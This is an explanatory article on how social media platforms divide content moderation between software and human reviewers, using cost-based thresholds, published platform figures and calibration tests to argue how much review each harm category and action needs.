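# How much human oversight each kind of harmful content gets in social media moderation, from random audit to mandatory review for child safety

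## How a moderation pipeline works and where people come into it

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them. On the largest social media platforms, software does most of this work. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals, according to figures reported by Social Media Today (2026). People still write the rules, decide cases the software cannot, hear appeals and check some of the decisions the software made on its own. How much human attention a post should get depends on its harm category, a class of violation such as spam, hateful conduct or child sexual exploitation, with its own rules and its own consequences of error. Deleting a harmless advert by mistake does far less harm than wrongly reporting a parent to the authorities for child abuse.

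### One post, from upload to appeal

When someone uploads a short video to TikTok, software scans the images, sound and text before anyone else can watch it. TikTok describes this step in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general.

It makes sense to start with hash matching, the check that takes the least computing power. The software turns a file into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for it on a list of hashes of files already known to break the rules. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, TikTok uses lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. If nothing matches, the file goes to classifiers, which are models that score how likely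 an item is to break a given rule. A single video may get one score for weapons and another for hate symbols. A large language model (LLM), which is a general-purpose model, may then read the item together with the written policy and give a judgement. TikTok told California that it is only starting to use LLMs, among other things to extract the factual claims from a video so that moderators can assess them faster.

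The system then uses each post's score to decide what happens to it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual arrangement as two score thresholds. If a post scores above the upper threshold, the software removes it without human review, which is called automated removal. If it scores below the lower threshold, the post goes up. The software sends anything in between to a human reviewer, which is called deferral. On TikTok, the reviewer either removes the video or lets it through.

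Lykouris and Weng object to keeping the thresholds fixed. A score is an average, so it hides how much the harm varies among similar posts. Insults that are always just barely over the line land in the middle band, where a reviewer has little to add, while a coded phrase that is harmless nine times in ten and a threat the tenth can score low enough to skip review altogether. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for the queue, so on a day with twice the usual uploads, twice as many posts wait for the same reviewers. Lykouris and Weng instead start with the expected loss if the software decides alone. The software will pick the less harmful error, so this loss is the smaller of the harm from keeping the post and the harm from removing it, multiplied by the time for which people would still view it. The post joins the queue only if that loss, suitably weighted, exceeds the loss from delay, which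 they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The model assumes that reviewers always find the right answer, but real reviewers make mistakes, so it probably overstates the benefit of human review somewhat.

After a video passes moderation, TikTok sends it to moderators for another review if it gets a high number of views, and users can report it. Facebook has a person process every notice of allegedly illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which also requires large platforms to publish moderation figures. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a median of 9.2 hours from notice to first action.

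If TikTok removes the video, it tells the uploader why and offers an appeal, which a human moderator decides. Users in the EU can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube as the platforms it covers.

### How the software errs

Hash matching finds only exact or near-exact copies of files already on the list, so it misses new abuse videos. False alarms come mostly from bad entries. One bad entry takes down every copy of an innocent file, so when a matching tool produces odd numbers, Meta's engineers have the entry itself reviewed again. A classifier can catch material nobody has seen before because it responds to patterns, but it also flags innocent things that share those patterns. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) reports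 two examples from the company, a kombucha bottle that resembles alcohol and a religious symbol that resembles an extremist logo. Classifiers also have trouble with satire and changing slang, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

LLMs should do better on these, since they can take in a caption, a joke and the rule's text together. Meta, which already uses LLMs for roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, claims that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta staff told the Guardian the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Both accounts can be true, because average accuracy across all posts may improve while accuracy in one small language gets worse. The models also learned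 from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, so they may well repeat those reviewers' habits.

### The actions, and how hard they are to undo

Removal is only one of the things a platform can do with a violating post.

| Action | Effect | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Demote | Fewer people see the post, or it drops out of recommendations | Easy, though the lost views do not come back |
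| Hide (provisional hold) | Nobody sees the item until a person has decided on it | Easy, if the decision comes soon |
| Remove | The post leaves the platform | Easy on paper; a timely post loses its moment |
| Suspend a feature | The user cannot, say, send direct messages for a while | Easy; the limit often ends by itself |
| Disable the account | The user loses access to everything in it | Possible, but the user stays locked out meanwhile |
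| Report to authorities | NCMEC or the police receive a report about the user | The platform can send a correction, but cannot recall what others have read or acted on |

Platforms sometimes use a harsher measure more often than a milder one. On Facebook in the EU, Meta counted 108.7 million account terminations in the first half of 2025, nearly all of them for account integrity, and 23.8 million removals of ordinary (unpaid) posts. After complaints, Meta restored about 786,000 posts and 862,000 accounts. The median time to decide a user's complaint was 0.9 hours, so a wrong removal is often brief for users who complain. There is no comparable complaint process for CyberTips, the reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that platforms send to NCMEC. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million of them in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*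 (2026).

### Measuring mistakes

If the software removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, and misses another 200 that violate the rules, its precision, the share of removals that were correct, is 950/1,000, or 95%. Its recall, the share of violating posts that it caught, is 950/(950 + 200), or about 83%. If there were 100,000 uploads in total, prevalence, the share of content that is violating, was 1.15% at upload and about 0.2% after the removals (200 of the remaining 99,000).

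Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. If it is raised until the software removes only 800 posts, perhaps just 10 of those removals are wrong. Precision rises to almost 99%, but 360 violating posts stay up and recall falls to 69%. Choosing a sensible threshold also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of items scored 0.9 turn out to violate the rules. If the 1,000 posts removed at the lower threshold had all scored around 0.99, the model was overconfident, because only 95% of them broke the rules.

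Platforms publish some of these numbers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures this by having people re-label a sample of the content it acted on; two may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. According to Social Media Today, TikTok claimed that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. That is hard to reconcile with the 8.8 million videos, about 5% of all removals, that TikTok restored worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, unless many of them had not been removed in error or the two figures cover rather different sets of decisions.

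Meta measures prevalence by views rather than posts, because a violating post may reach a million people or none. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

The overturn rate, the share of automated actions later reversed, is easier to compute but much less informative. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025, whereas the sampled precision in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) implied that about a tenth of removals were wrong. The two figures cover different periods and sets of actions, but the overturn rate would be expected to be lower if many people never appeal. Meta calls the overturn rate an approximate indicator. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

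A single average can also mislead across harm categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) points out that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of violence and incitement. In a hypothetical quarter with 300 million spam removals at 98% precision and 8 million violence removals at 70%, overall precision would be 97.3%. Applying that average to the violence category would predict about 220,000 wrong removals instead of 2.4 million. Meta therefore measures precision by category before calculating the number of wrong removals. Averages over time can mislead in the same way. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrong removals for what Meta called a very brief period.

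### Why people cannot review everything

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, an eight-hour shift covers 960 videos, and the company would need some 480,000 people on shift every day of the week. It has thousands of safety staff. For Facebook and Instagram Meta speaks of hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter. Read that as 200 billion, the lowest it can mean, and set against it all of the roughly 40,000 people whom Meta counted in safety and security in 2025, many of whom review nothing: each would have about half a second per item. (The older figures that Lykouris and Weng cite, 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, already came to 4 million posts per reviewer per month.)

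Removals are far fewer than posts. TikTok took down 188.3 million videos in the same quarter, and about 2,150 people working each day could have reviewed all of them at 30 seconds each. There are too many posts for people to review them all, but enough reviewers could check everything the software is about to remove. This would be difficult in practice because the software flags more than it removes, and hard cases take longer than 30 seconds. Violating posts would also stay up or be held while they wait for review, and reviewers would have to watch a lot of distressing material that they now avoid because software handles it.

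Moderators are also unevenly spread across languages, and their number at TikTok is falling. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from the 6,354 that Euronews (2024) reported for the first half of 2024. Meta's figures for 2025 add up to 7,932 reviewers across the EU's official languages, plus about 4,600 worldwide for content such as nudity, where language hardly matters. Of the 7,932, three worked in Estonian and one in Maltese, so a rule that a person must read every Maltese post before removal would depend on a single reviewer.

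### Three places for a person to stand

A person can review a post before the platform acts on it, afterwards as part of a sample, or only when someone complains. Complaints are the cheapest trigger for review, and they correct many decisions. Platforms in the EU reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. But only a minority of users complain. In a half-year when Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, it received 2.25 million complaints about removals, fewer than one for every ten. Users whose reports Facebook had rejected filed another 1.94 million complaints, which led to about 190,000 further removals. Complaints do not bring a person in when nobody reports a post or when an author does not contest a removal.

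A platform can instead set the level of human involvement in advance by assigning each kind of content to an oversight tier. In the lightest tier, audit afterwards, the software removes content on its own, and people later re-judge a random sample of its decisions to estimate how many were wrong. This random audit suits spam and other categories where the software is reliable and mistakes are easy to repair. A stricter tier, review before action, requires a person to look at the item before a stated action goes ahead, however confident the software is, because an error would do grave damage. Child safety is the usual candidate. Decision by a person is the tier for borderline cases, where the software gives no clear answer or trained reviewers disagree. The right to appeal remains in every tier.

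Whether a person reviews content depends largely on the action the platform is taking. In its California filing, TikTok lists youth safety, along with nudity, as an example of the clear-cut violations that its software removes automatically, which suggests that child safety content does not always wait for a reviewer. Human review may come later, at a different step. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderators, it said that people would still decide critical cases such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*.

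## Choosing the oversight tier for each kind of harm

Platforms use oversight tiers to put reviewers' time where it prevents the most damage. To assign a tier, a platform has to compare the damage from acting wrongly on an item, the damage from leaving it alone, and the reviewer time needed to check it. Most platforms probably do this by judgement, one category at a time, but simple arithmetic makes the comparison explicit and shows why a single category can need different tiers for different actions.

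### What to ask about a category

To choose an oversight tier, a platform should first consider how a wrong action would affect the user and whether anyone could undo it. A mistaken police report harms a user far more than a wrongly removed advert, and is much harder to undo.

The choice of tier also depends on how much harm a missed post does. Most spam wastes a few seconds, while an image of child abuse harms the child again each time someone shares it. The speed of review is a separate factor, because reviewing a post after most of its audience has seen it prevents very little harm. Meta orders its review queue by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation, so that posts about terrorism or suicide, and anything spreading fast, reach a reviewer early.

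Categories also differ in how much context a decision requires. Software can usually detect nudity from a picture alone, but it cannot tell from the words "I'm going to kill you" whether the writer is threatening a former partner or playing a video game with a friend. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA, reports that some platforms say they use automated tools to flag content at scale and pass it to trained reviewers when it needs more nuanced judgement. The Board is careful not to call this good practice.

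Volume determines what reviewers give up to review a post, because their time is limited. If spam doubles overnight and the number of reviewers stays the same, each spam review takes time from something more important.

Finally, the law may limit the choice of tier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that makes an automated decision about a customer's contract and can protect her interests by running a phone line where she can ask a human to reconsider. But much automated decision-making supplements human judgement, so it appears to escape the restriction. The DSA requires people to be involved in deciding appeals, but for risks in general it requires only that the largest platforms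 take measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risk. A platform can argue for quite different tiers under that wording.

### Finding the cheapest option

Suppose the software estimates that an item breaks the rules with probability p. The platform can act on the item without review, leave it alone or have a person look at it.

Acting without review does damage only if the item is innocent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × W, where W is the damage from a wrong action. Leaving the item alone does damage only if it breaks the rules, so the expected loss is p × M, where M is the damage from a miss. A review always incurs a loss of R, which covers the reviewer's pay, the strain of looking at the material and the delay to everything else in the queue. The platform should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

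The thresholds follow from comparing each unreviewed option with a review:

- Acting is cheaper than reviewing if (1 − p) × W < R, which means p > 1 − R/W.
- Leaving the item alone is cheaper than reviewing if p × M < R, which means p < R/M.

A person should review posts that fall between the two thresholds. This band narrows as the cost of a review, R, rises, and it disappears once R exceeds W × M/(W + M). The platform should then use a single threshold, W/(W + M), acting on every post above it and leaving the rest. Lykouris and Weng's queueing model has the same basic structure, except that the cost of a review rises and falls with the number of posts already waiting.

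This simple version assumes that the reviewer is always right and that no harm occurs while the item waits for review. Neither assumption is true, and dropping them has a large enough effect to be worth calculating after the simple version.

### Spam

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the units are arbitrary. Let a missed spam post cost 1. Deleting a genuine post by mistake is worse, because it annoys the author and removes something people wanted to read, so let W be 5. A quick review costs 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, like all the costs in this section.

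| Probability that the post is spam | Remove unreviewed | Leave up | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Remove |

The upper threshold is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96 and the lower one is 0.2/1 = 0.2. Software should remove posts that score above 0.96 and leave up those below 0.2, and a person should decide on the posts in between. If the filter is good, most spam will score above 0.96, so spam belongs in the lightest tier, where people audit the software's decisions afterwards and review only the remaining posts themselves.

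A flood of spam can make that remainder too expensive to review. If the queue grows until each review effectively costs 0.9, the band closes, because 0.9 is more than 5 × 1/(5 + 1), or 0.83. The platform's best option is then to remove everything above 0.83 and accept more mistakes.

### A child safety case

Suppose the software suspects a user of sharing CSAM, and acting means removing the item, banning the account and reporting the user to the police. A wrong action counts as a loss of 500 and a miss as a loss of 200. A review counts as a loss of 1, five times as much as for spam, because it takes longer and is much harder on the reviewer.

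The lower threshold is 1/200, or 0.005, and the upper one is 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. A probability of 1 in 200 is therefore enough to justify a review, and the software may act alone only when it would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 500 cases. Even at a probability of 0.99, acting without review has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for the review. Nearly everything a classifier flags will fall between the two thresholds, so the bundle belongs in the tier of review before action.

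The rule does not quite support *mandatory* review, though. Above a score of 0.998, it still favours letting the software act. To justify a review at 0.9999, a wrong action would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as an extra review. Requiring review without exception therefore needs a further argument, and there are at least two. The first is that the highest scores are the hardest to trust, since a model whose scores imply one error in 1,000 cases may really make one in 100. The second is moral, that perhaps nobody should be reported to the police on a machine's output alone, however accurate it is. This second argument adds a constraint to the calculation that no value of W can capture.

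The platform can also consider the actions separately. If the user is innocent, hiding the item does far less damage than removing it, banning the user and calling the police, say 2 instead of 500. Hiding has a lower expected loss than leaving the item up if (1 − p) × 2 < p × 200, which is true when p, the chance that the item is CSAM, is above 2/202, or about 0.01. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 10 for leaving the item up, 1.9 for hiding it, and 475 for removing it, banning the user and calling the police without review. Review still has the lowest expected loss at 5%, but the software can hide the item until the review happens.

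The oversight tier depends on the action as well as the category of harm, so child safety does not have a single tier. Software may reasonably hide an item on fairly slight evidence, but it should not ban or report anyone by itself, even on much stronger evidence.

### Slow queues and fallible reviewers

Separating the actions becomes more important when waiting does harm. Suppose a tenth of the harm from a missed item, 20 of the 200 units, happens while the item sits in the queue and people can still see it. The expected loss from sending an item to review then rises from 1 to 1 + 20p, and the threshold above which the software should carry out the whole bundle of actions alone falls from 0.998 to about 0.96. Because the bundle includes a report to the police, delays in the queue would then justify letting software make more of those reports without human review.

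This is a bad argument because the platform can hide the item while it waits for the review. The expected loss from reviewing is then at most 1 + 2(1 − p), since an innocent user only loses the item for a while, and the threshold for the ban and the report goes back up to 0.998. At a probability of 0.96, the expected loss is about 20 if the item stays visible during review and about 1.1 if it is hidden.

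How long items wait depends on the platform and on how it learned of them. For the United States in the second half of 2025, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reports median times from detection to final action of three minutes for child sexual exploitation, eight for self-harm and suicide, and under one for spam. The harm done during waits this short could fairly be ignored, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and these figures leave out the time before Snap detects an item. Users' notices on Facebook took far longer, a median of 9.2 hours.

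Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the band of probabilities in which human review is worthwhile. If a reviewer is wrong in 2% of cases, whether or not the content is harmful, review in the child safety case costs R plus 2% of what the errors would cost. The band then shrinks from 0.005–0.998 to about 0.05–0.99. At a probability of 0.995, a well-calibrated model acting alone would do less damage on average than a single reviewer with that error rate.

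The platform could respond by dropping the human reviewer above a probability of 0.99 or by adding a second one. If two people judge each item and a third breaks ties, the error rate falls to around one in 850, assuming their errors are independent. At a probability of 0.99, the total cost is then about 2.3, compared with 5.1 for a single reviewer and 5 for the software alone. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers with the same training and instructions will share some of their mistakes. Still, adding a second reviewer costs little compared with a W of 500, but for spam it would almost never be worth the money.

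### What Facebook's removals look like

Real platforms do not publish their W, M and R, but Meta has published, for each category, how many posts it removed from Facebook in the EU and how many of those removals were automated. The table covers ordinary posts from January to June 2025, with percentages calculated from Meta's counts.

| Category | Posts removed | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99.4% |
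| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 93.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 90.7% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and explicit language | 645,031 | 78.1% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 76.9% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 71.2% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 70.8% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68.1% |
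| Intellectual property | 1,204,943 | 60.0% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 53.9% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49.1% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 43.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 14.7% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11.1% |
| All removals, including other categories | 23,800,120 | 81.3% |

The extremes are roughly what we would expect from the seven questions. Spam is plentiful and mistakes about it do little harm, and nudity is usually visible in the image. Whether a post is bullying or a threat depends on who is talking to whom. Without spam, the overall figure would fall from 81.3% to 65.8%.

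Most child safety removals from Facebook were automated, contrary to the usual description that a person checks this content first. The automated share was 76.9%, well above the average for everything other than spam, and a person took part in only about 87,000 of the 378,000 removals.

Volume does not justify skipping human review either. At 30 seconds per item, two people on shift each day could have looked at all 290,589 automated removals in this category, and at five minutes per item, 17 people could have. The true number would be higher, because these estimates ignore language and the items that the software flagged but did not remove. A company with thousands of reviewers could still supply enough people. More likely reasons for relying on automation are that it is faster, it spares reviewers the material, and some of the material needs no fresh judgement.

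That last reason complicates the meaning of "automated". Meta typically removes whatever its hash matching finds, and if a person judged the original, each removal rests on that earlier human decision. Some platforms told the European Board for Digital Services that they find and remove known CSAM this way. Counting removals only as automated or not doesn't capture such cases very well. Pinterest has used three categories in its own reporting: automated, manual and hybrid.

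The category is also much wider than CSAM. Its name includes nudity, which may mean a family's beach photo, and exploitation can consist entirely of words. Meta's CyberTips give some idea of the mix. Meta sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos containing CSAM, and more than 660,000, about a quarter, concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult soliciting images from a minor or trying to arrange a meeting. These figures are worldwide and count reports rather than removals, so the proportions on Facebook in the EU could be quite different.

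Because the category is so mixed, the automated share for CSAM itself could differ from 76.9%. If CSAM made up less than 23% of the removals, people could have reviewed every piece of it and left the software to remove only the milder material. That seems very unlikely, because known CSAM is the easiest part of the category to match. The automated share for CSAM may well be above 76.9%. The figure also doesn't show whether a person looks before Meta bans a user or files a report, the actions with the large W.

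### The same harm, a different action

In Meta's figures, the level of review seems to vary with the action. In the same six months, Facebook demoted 2,119 posts for bullying, all automatically, but only 14.7% of its removals for bullying were automated. For violence and incitement, all 5,635 demotions were automated, compared with 11.1% of removals. For hateful conduct, almost all of the 48,115 demotions were automated, compared with 49.1% of removals. A demoted post stays on the platform, so a mistaken demotion does less harm than a mistaken removal, and there is less reason to pay for a reviewer.

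The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta says that a demotion does not mean a post broke its rules, and there are very few demotions for bullying and violence compared with removals. Meta may also have designed demotion for software from the start.

Account terminations seem to contradict this, since 96.9% were automated even though termination is harsher than removing a post. But most were account integrity cases, presumably mostly fake accounts, where there is often no genuine user to wrong. Excluding account integrity and fraud, about 2.1 million terminations remain, of which 77.0% were automated. Meta does not break these down by harm. It would be useful to know how many were for child safety, because the illustrative costs above would justify human review in almost all of those cases.

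### Since 2025

The automated shares are probably higher now. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta cut its moderators in the EU from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its August 2026 reports, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI systems. TikTok's automated share in the EU, for all categories combined, was already high and rose only from 93.8% in the second half of 2025 to 94.1% in the first half of 2026.

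Comparing categories over time has become harder, at least for now. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms published the first reports in a common format in February 2026, and the largest ones must report every six months. The categories now match those of the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of the explanations that platforms give users whose posts they restrict (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). This should make it easier to compare TikTok with Facebook. But the new category for the protection of minors may not contain the same posts as Meta's old one, so relabelling alone could explain a change from 76.9%.

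The common categories are also flawed because they overlap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used large language models to map them onto the platforms' terms and conditions, and found that a rule could often go under several categories. This finding is tentative because the mapping agreed only modestly with a single human annotator's, but some of the overlap is plain from the published list of categories.

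Overlap between categories matters because a platform that sets tiers by category has to sort each item before deciding how carefully to check it. For example, a sexual image may show someone who could be 17 or 20. If the software files it under adult nudity, it may be removed automatically, but if the software files it under child exploitation, a person may have to look at it before the platform takes any further step. Because the sorting can be wrong, it would be sensible to give an item the stricter tier whenever a stricter category is reasonably likely.

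### Whose costs?

An obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. Nobody knows how much it harms a family when a software error brings the police to their door, so 500 is no better supported than 300 or 5,000. Some people would add that it is wrong to measure that harm on the same scale as a reviewer's wages.

But a platform that uses thresholds has already put wrong removals, misses and reviews on the same scale, even if nobody wrote the values down. The formulas above give W/R = 1/(1 − upper threshold) and M/R = 1/(lower threshold). If a platform removes posts above 0.96 and ignores them below 0.2, it behaves as if a wrong removal were 25 times as bad as having to review a post and five times as bad as a miss. It may have chosen the thresholds to fit the number of reviewers it had, without anyone believing in those ratios, but the effect on users is the same. A platform that refuses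 to estimate these values ends up setting its thresholds by habit or budget.

The estimates can also be rough. If W in the child safety case is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the upper threshold moves to 0.98 or 0.9998, and people still review nearly everything in doubt. The spam threshold is more sensitive to errors in W. With W at 0.5 instead of 5, the software should remove everything above 0.6, and with W at 50, only what is above 0.996. But the platform can try a threshold for spam and see how many users complain.

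I find the other half of the complaint harder to answer, namely that the platform chooses the costs.

The platform pays for every review, while the wrongly banned user or the abused child bears most of W or M. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to fund too little review, even if it applies the rule perfectly. It can also change how it weighs W against M without consulting anyone. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and it later reported fewer mistakes thanks to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". In terms of the rule, Meta had raised W relative to M. That may have been an improvement, but neither users nor the people whom the extra missed posts might harm had a say in it.

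Outsiders cannot easily check which costs a platform's decisions imply. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined the format of the explanations in the DSA Transparency Database and found that each one shows whether the decision was automated, but does not contain enough information to work out how the platform reached it. Meta's reported 91% precision for Facebook does not reveal the thresholds either, because it is an average, and the least certain post that the software removes will be well below it. A regulator who wanted to argue about the costs would do better to ask for the upper and lower thresholds for each category and each action, since these are enough to calculate the ratios between W, M and R.

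## Testing software before it may remove content on its own

How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the scores are. If a platform removes every post that scores above 0.96, on the grounds that at least 96% of such posts are spam, it needs to check that this is true of its own current posts in each language it serves, and it can do so before any user loses a post. The sensible order is to write the rule, label a set of current posts, compare the scores with the labels and choose a threshold. The software then runs for a while without acting, and people judge what it would have removed. The platform switches it on for part of the traffic only after that review.

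### The rule and the test set

The rule has to be specific enough that two trained reviewers usually give the same answer, because the software will be tested against their answers. If they keep disagreeing, the platform should rewrite the rule before testing the software. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) use the LLM itself to find gaps in the rules. Besides answering yes or no, it can label the evidence inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing, or indicate that the rule's definition does not settle the case. Posts with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, and gaps in a rule go back to the people who write it.

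The test posts should be current and have the same mix of harmful and benign content as the platform. Public benchmarks don't have this mix. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, from seven benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of the benign items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, so about 89% of its flags were correct. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rules, the same error rates would produce about 81 correct flags and 960 wrong ones per 10,000 posts, so about 8% of flags would be correct.

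In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues describe letting a model report toxic comments to the moderators of one Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

Testers should count copies of the same post once, since 300 copies of one meme provide little more information about the software than a single copy does. They should also guard against label errors. If reviewers mislabel 2% of posts, a system with a true precision of 97% will appear to have a precision of about 95.1%. Having two reviewers label each post and a third settle disagreements removes most of that error.

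### What a score of 0.99 is worth

To check calibration, the platform sorts the labelled posts into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its posts that violate the rule. LLMs tend to be poorly calibrated. Hu found all six general-purpose models overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 13 to 37 percentage points.

A correction called temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number T, and converts the result back. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with a T of 2.7 and 0.62 with a T of 9.0.

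But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the posts, so if wrong decisions are mixed with right ones at the top of the list, no threshold will separate them. Hu also measured what happens when people take over the half of the decisions in which a model is least confident. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% overall. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, although that model had almost the lowest calibration error of the six. These are small open models, and a large platform probably has better ones, but it would still need to test both their calibration and how well their confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

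In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Jev's most confident decisions were consistently more accurate than its decisions overall, while the model Laya's confidence was much less useful for automation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often a model is wrong when it is more than 90% confident. This figure is more useful to a platform than an average, because those are the decisions it would automate. The paper finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, have less reliable confidence estimates. Asking a model to reason step by step first does not solve the problem, as Bachar and colleagues found that this inflated its confidence.

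The platform has to repeat the check for each language. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) notes that massively multilingual models are worse calibrated in languages with little training data. On general knowledge questions, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured a calibration error for Qwen 2.5 of 27 points in such languages, compared with 17 in well-resourced ones. Even in Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 11% in English, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

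*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) comes closer to moderation than those two measurements, neither of which involved it. Native speakers gave 100 derogatory Bangla terms an average severity of 2.99 out of 5, and LLMs gave them 3.88. Software using a severity threshold that works in English could therefore take down a lot of mild Bangla slang.

Wrongful removals are a concern in widely spoken languages too. After Maltese, Meta reversed automated removals on Facebook most often in Italian (23.1%), Spanish (20.6%) and Dutch (20.3%) in early 2025, compared with 6.4% in Estonian. The software may do better in Estonian, or fewer Estonians may appeal. Only labelled samples in each language can show which explanation is right.

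Some errors also remain at any confidence threshold. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gave LLM classifiers sentences that differed only in the target group. The classifiers could treat a sentence about trans people as hate speech and the same sentence about women as a personal dispute. They were about equally confident when wrong for every group, so raising the threshold did not close the gap between groups. A platform would notice this gap only if it broke down its test results by target group.

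### Choosing the threshold

In this example with invented numbers, a platform wants at least 95% of its automated removals in some category to be correct. Reviewers label a random sample of 500 current posts that the software scored 0.80 or higher.

| Remove posts scoring at least | Posts in sample | Correct | Precision | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 149 | 99.3% | 96.3% |
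| 0.97 | 240 | 236 | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 292 | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 381 | 95.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 455 | 91.0% | 88.2% |

The last column is the bottom of a 95% confidence range, the lowest precision that is still reasonably compatible with the sample. For a sample of n posts with a share p correct, and z = 1.96, the common Wilson formula gives

lower limit = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

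The safer threshold is the lowest score at which the lower limit for precision meets the target, which is 0.97. The precision estimate itself meets the target at 0.90, but a system with a true precision of 93% could also get 381 out of 400 right, and it would make 7,000 mistakes in every 100,000 removals instead of the permitted 5,000.

This caution creates more work for reviewers, who now check 160 of the 400 posts that scored above 0.90. If the platform gets 40,000 such posts a day, reviewers would have to check 16,000 of them. At 30 seconds per post, that would take about 17 people working eight-hour shifts.

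Labelling more posts can justify a lower threshold. If reviewers had labelled 450 posts above 0.95 and found 12 mistakes, the same error rate as before, the lower limit would be 95.4% and 0.95 would pass. The team should fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding posts until the limit reaches the target, a bad threshold will eventually pass by luck. A threshold of 0.90 would need about 28,000 labels to pass at its present precision, which is hardly worth the effort.

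Precision averaged over all posts above the threshold can also be high when decisions near the threshold are bad. In the sample, 56 of the 60 posts scored between 0.95 and 0.97 were violations, or 93%. With the spam costs used earlier, the software should act alone only when a post is at least 96% likely to be a violation, so people should review the posts in this band even if the average precision above 0.95 met the target.

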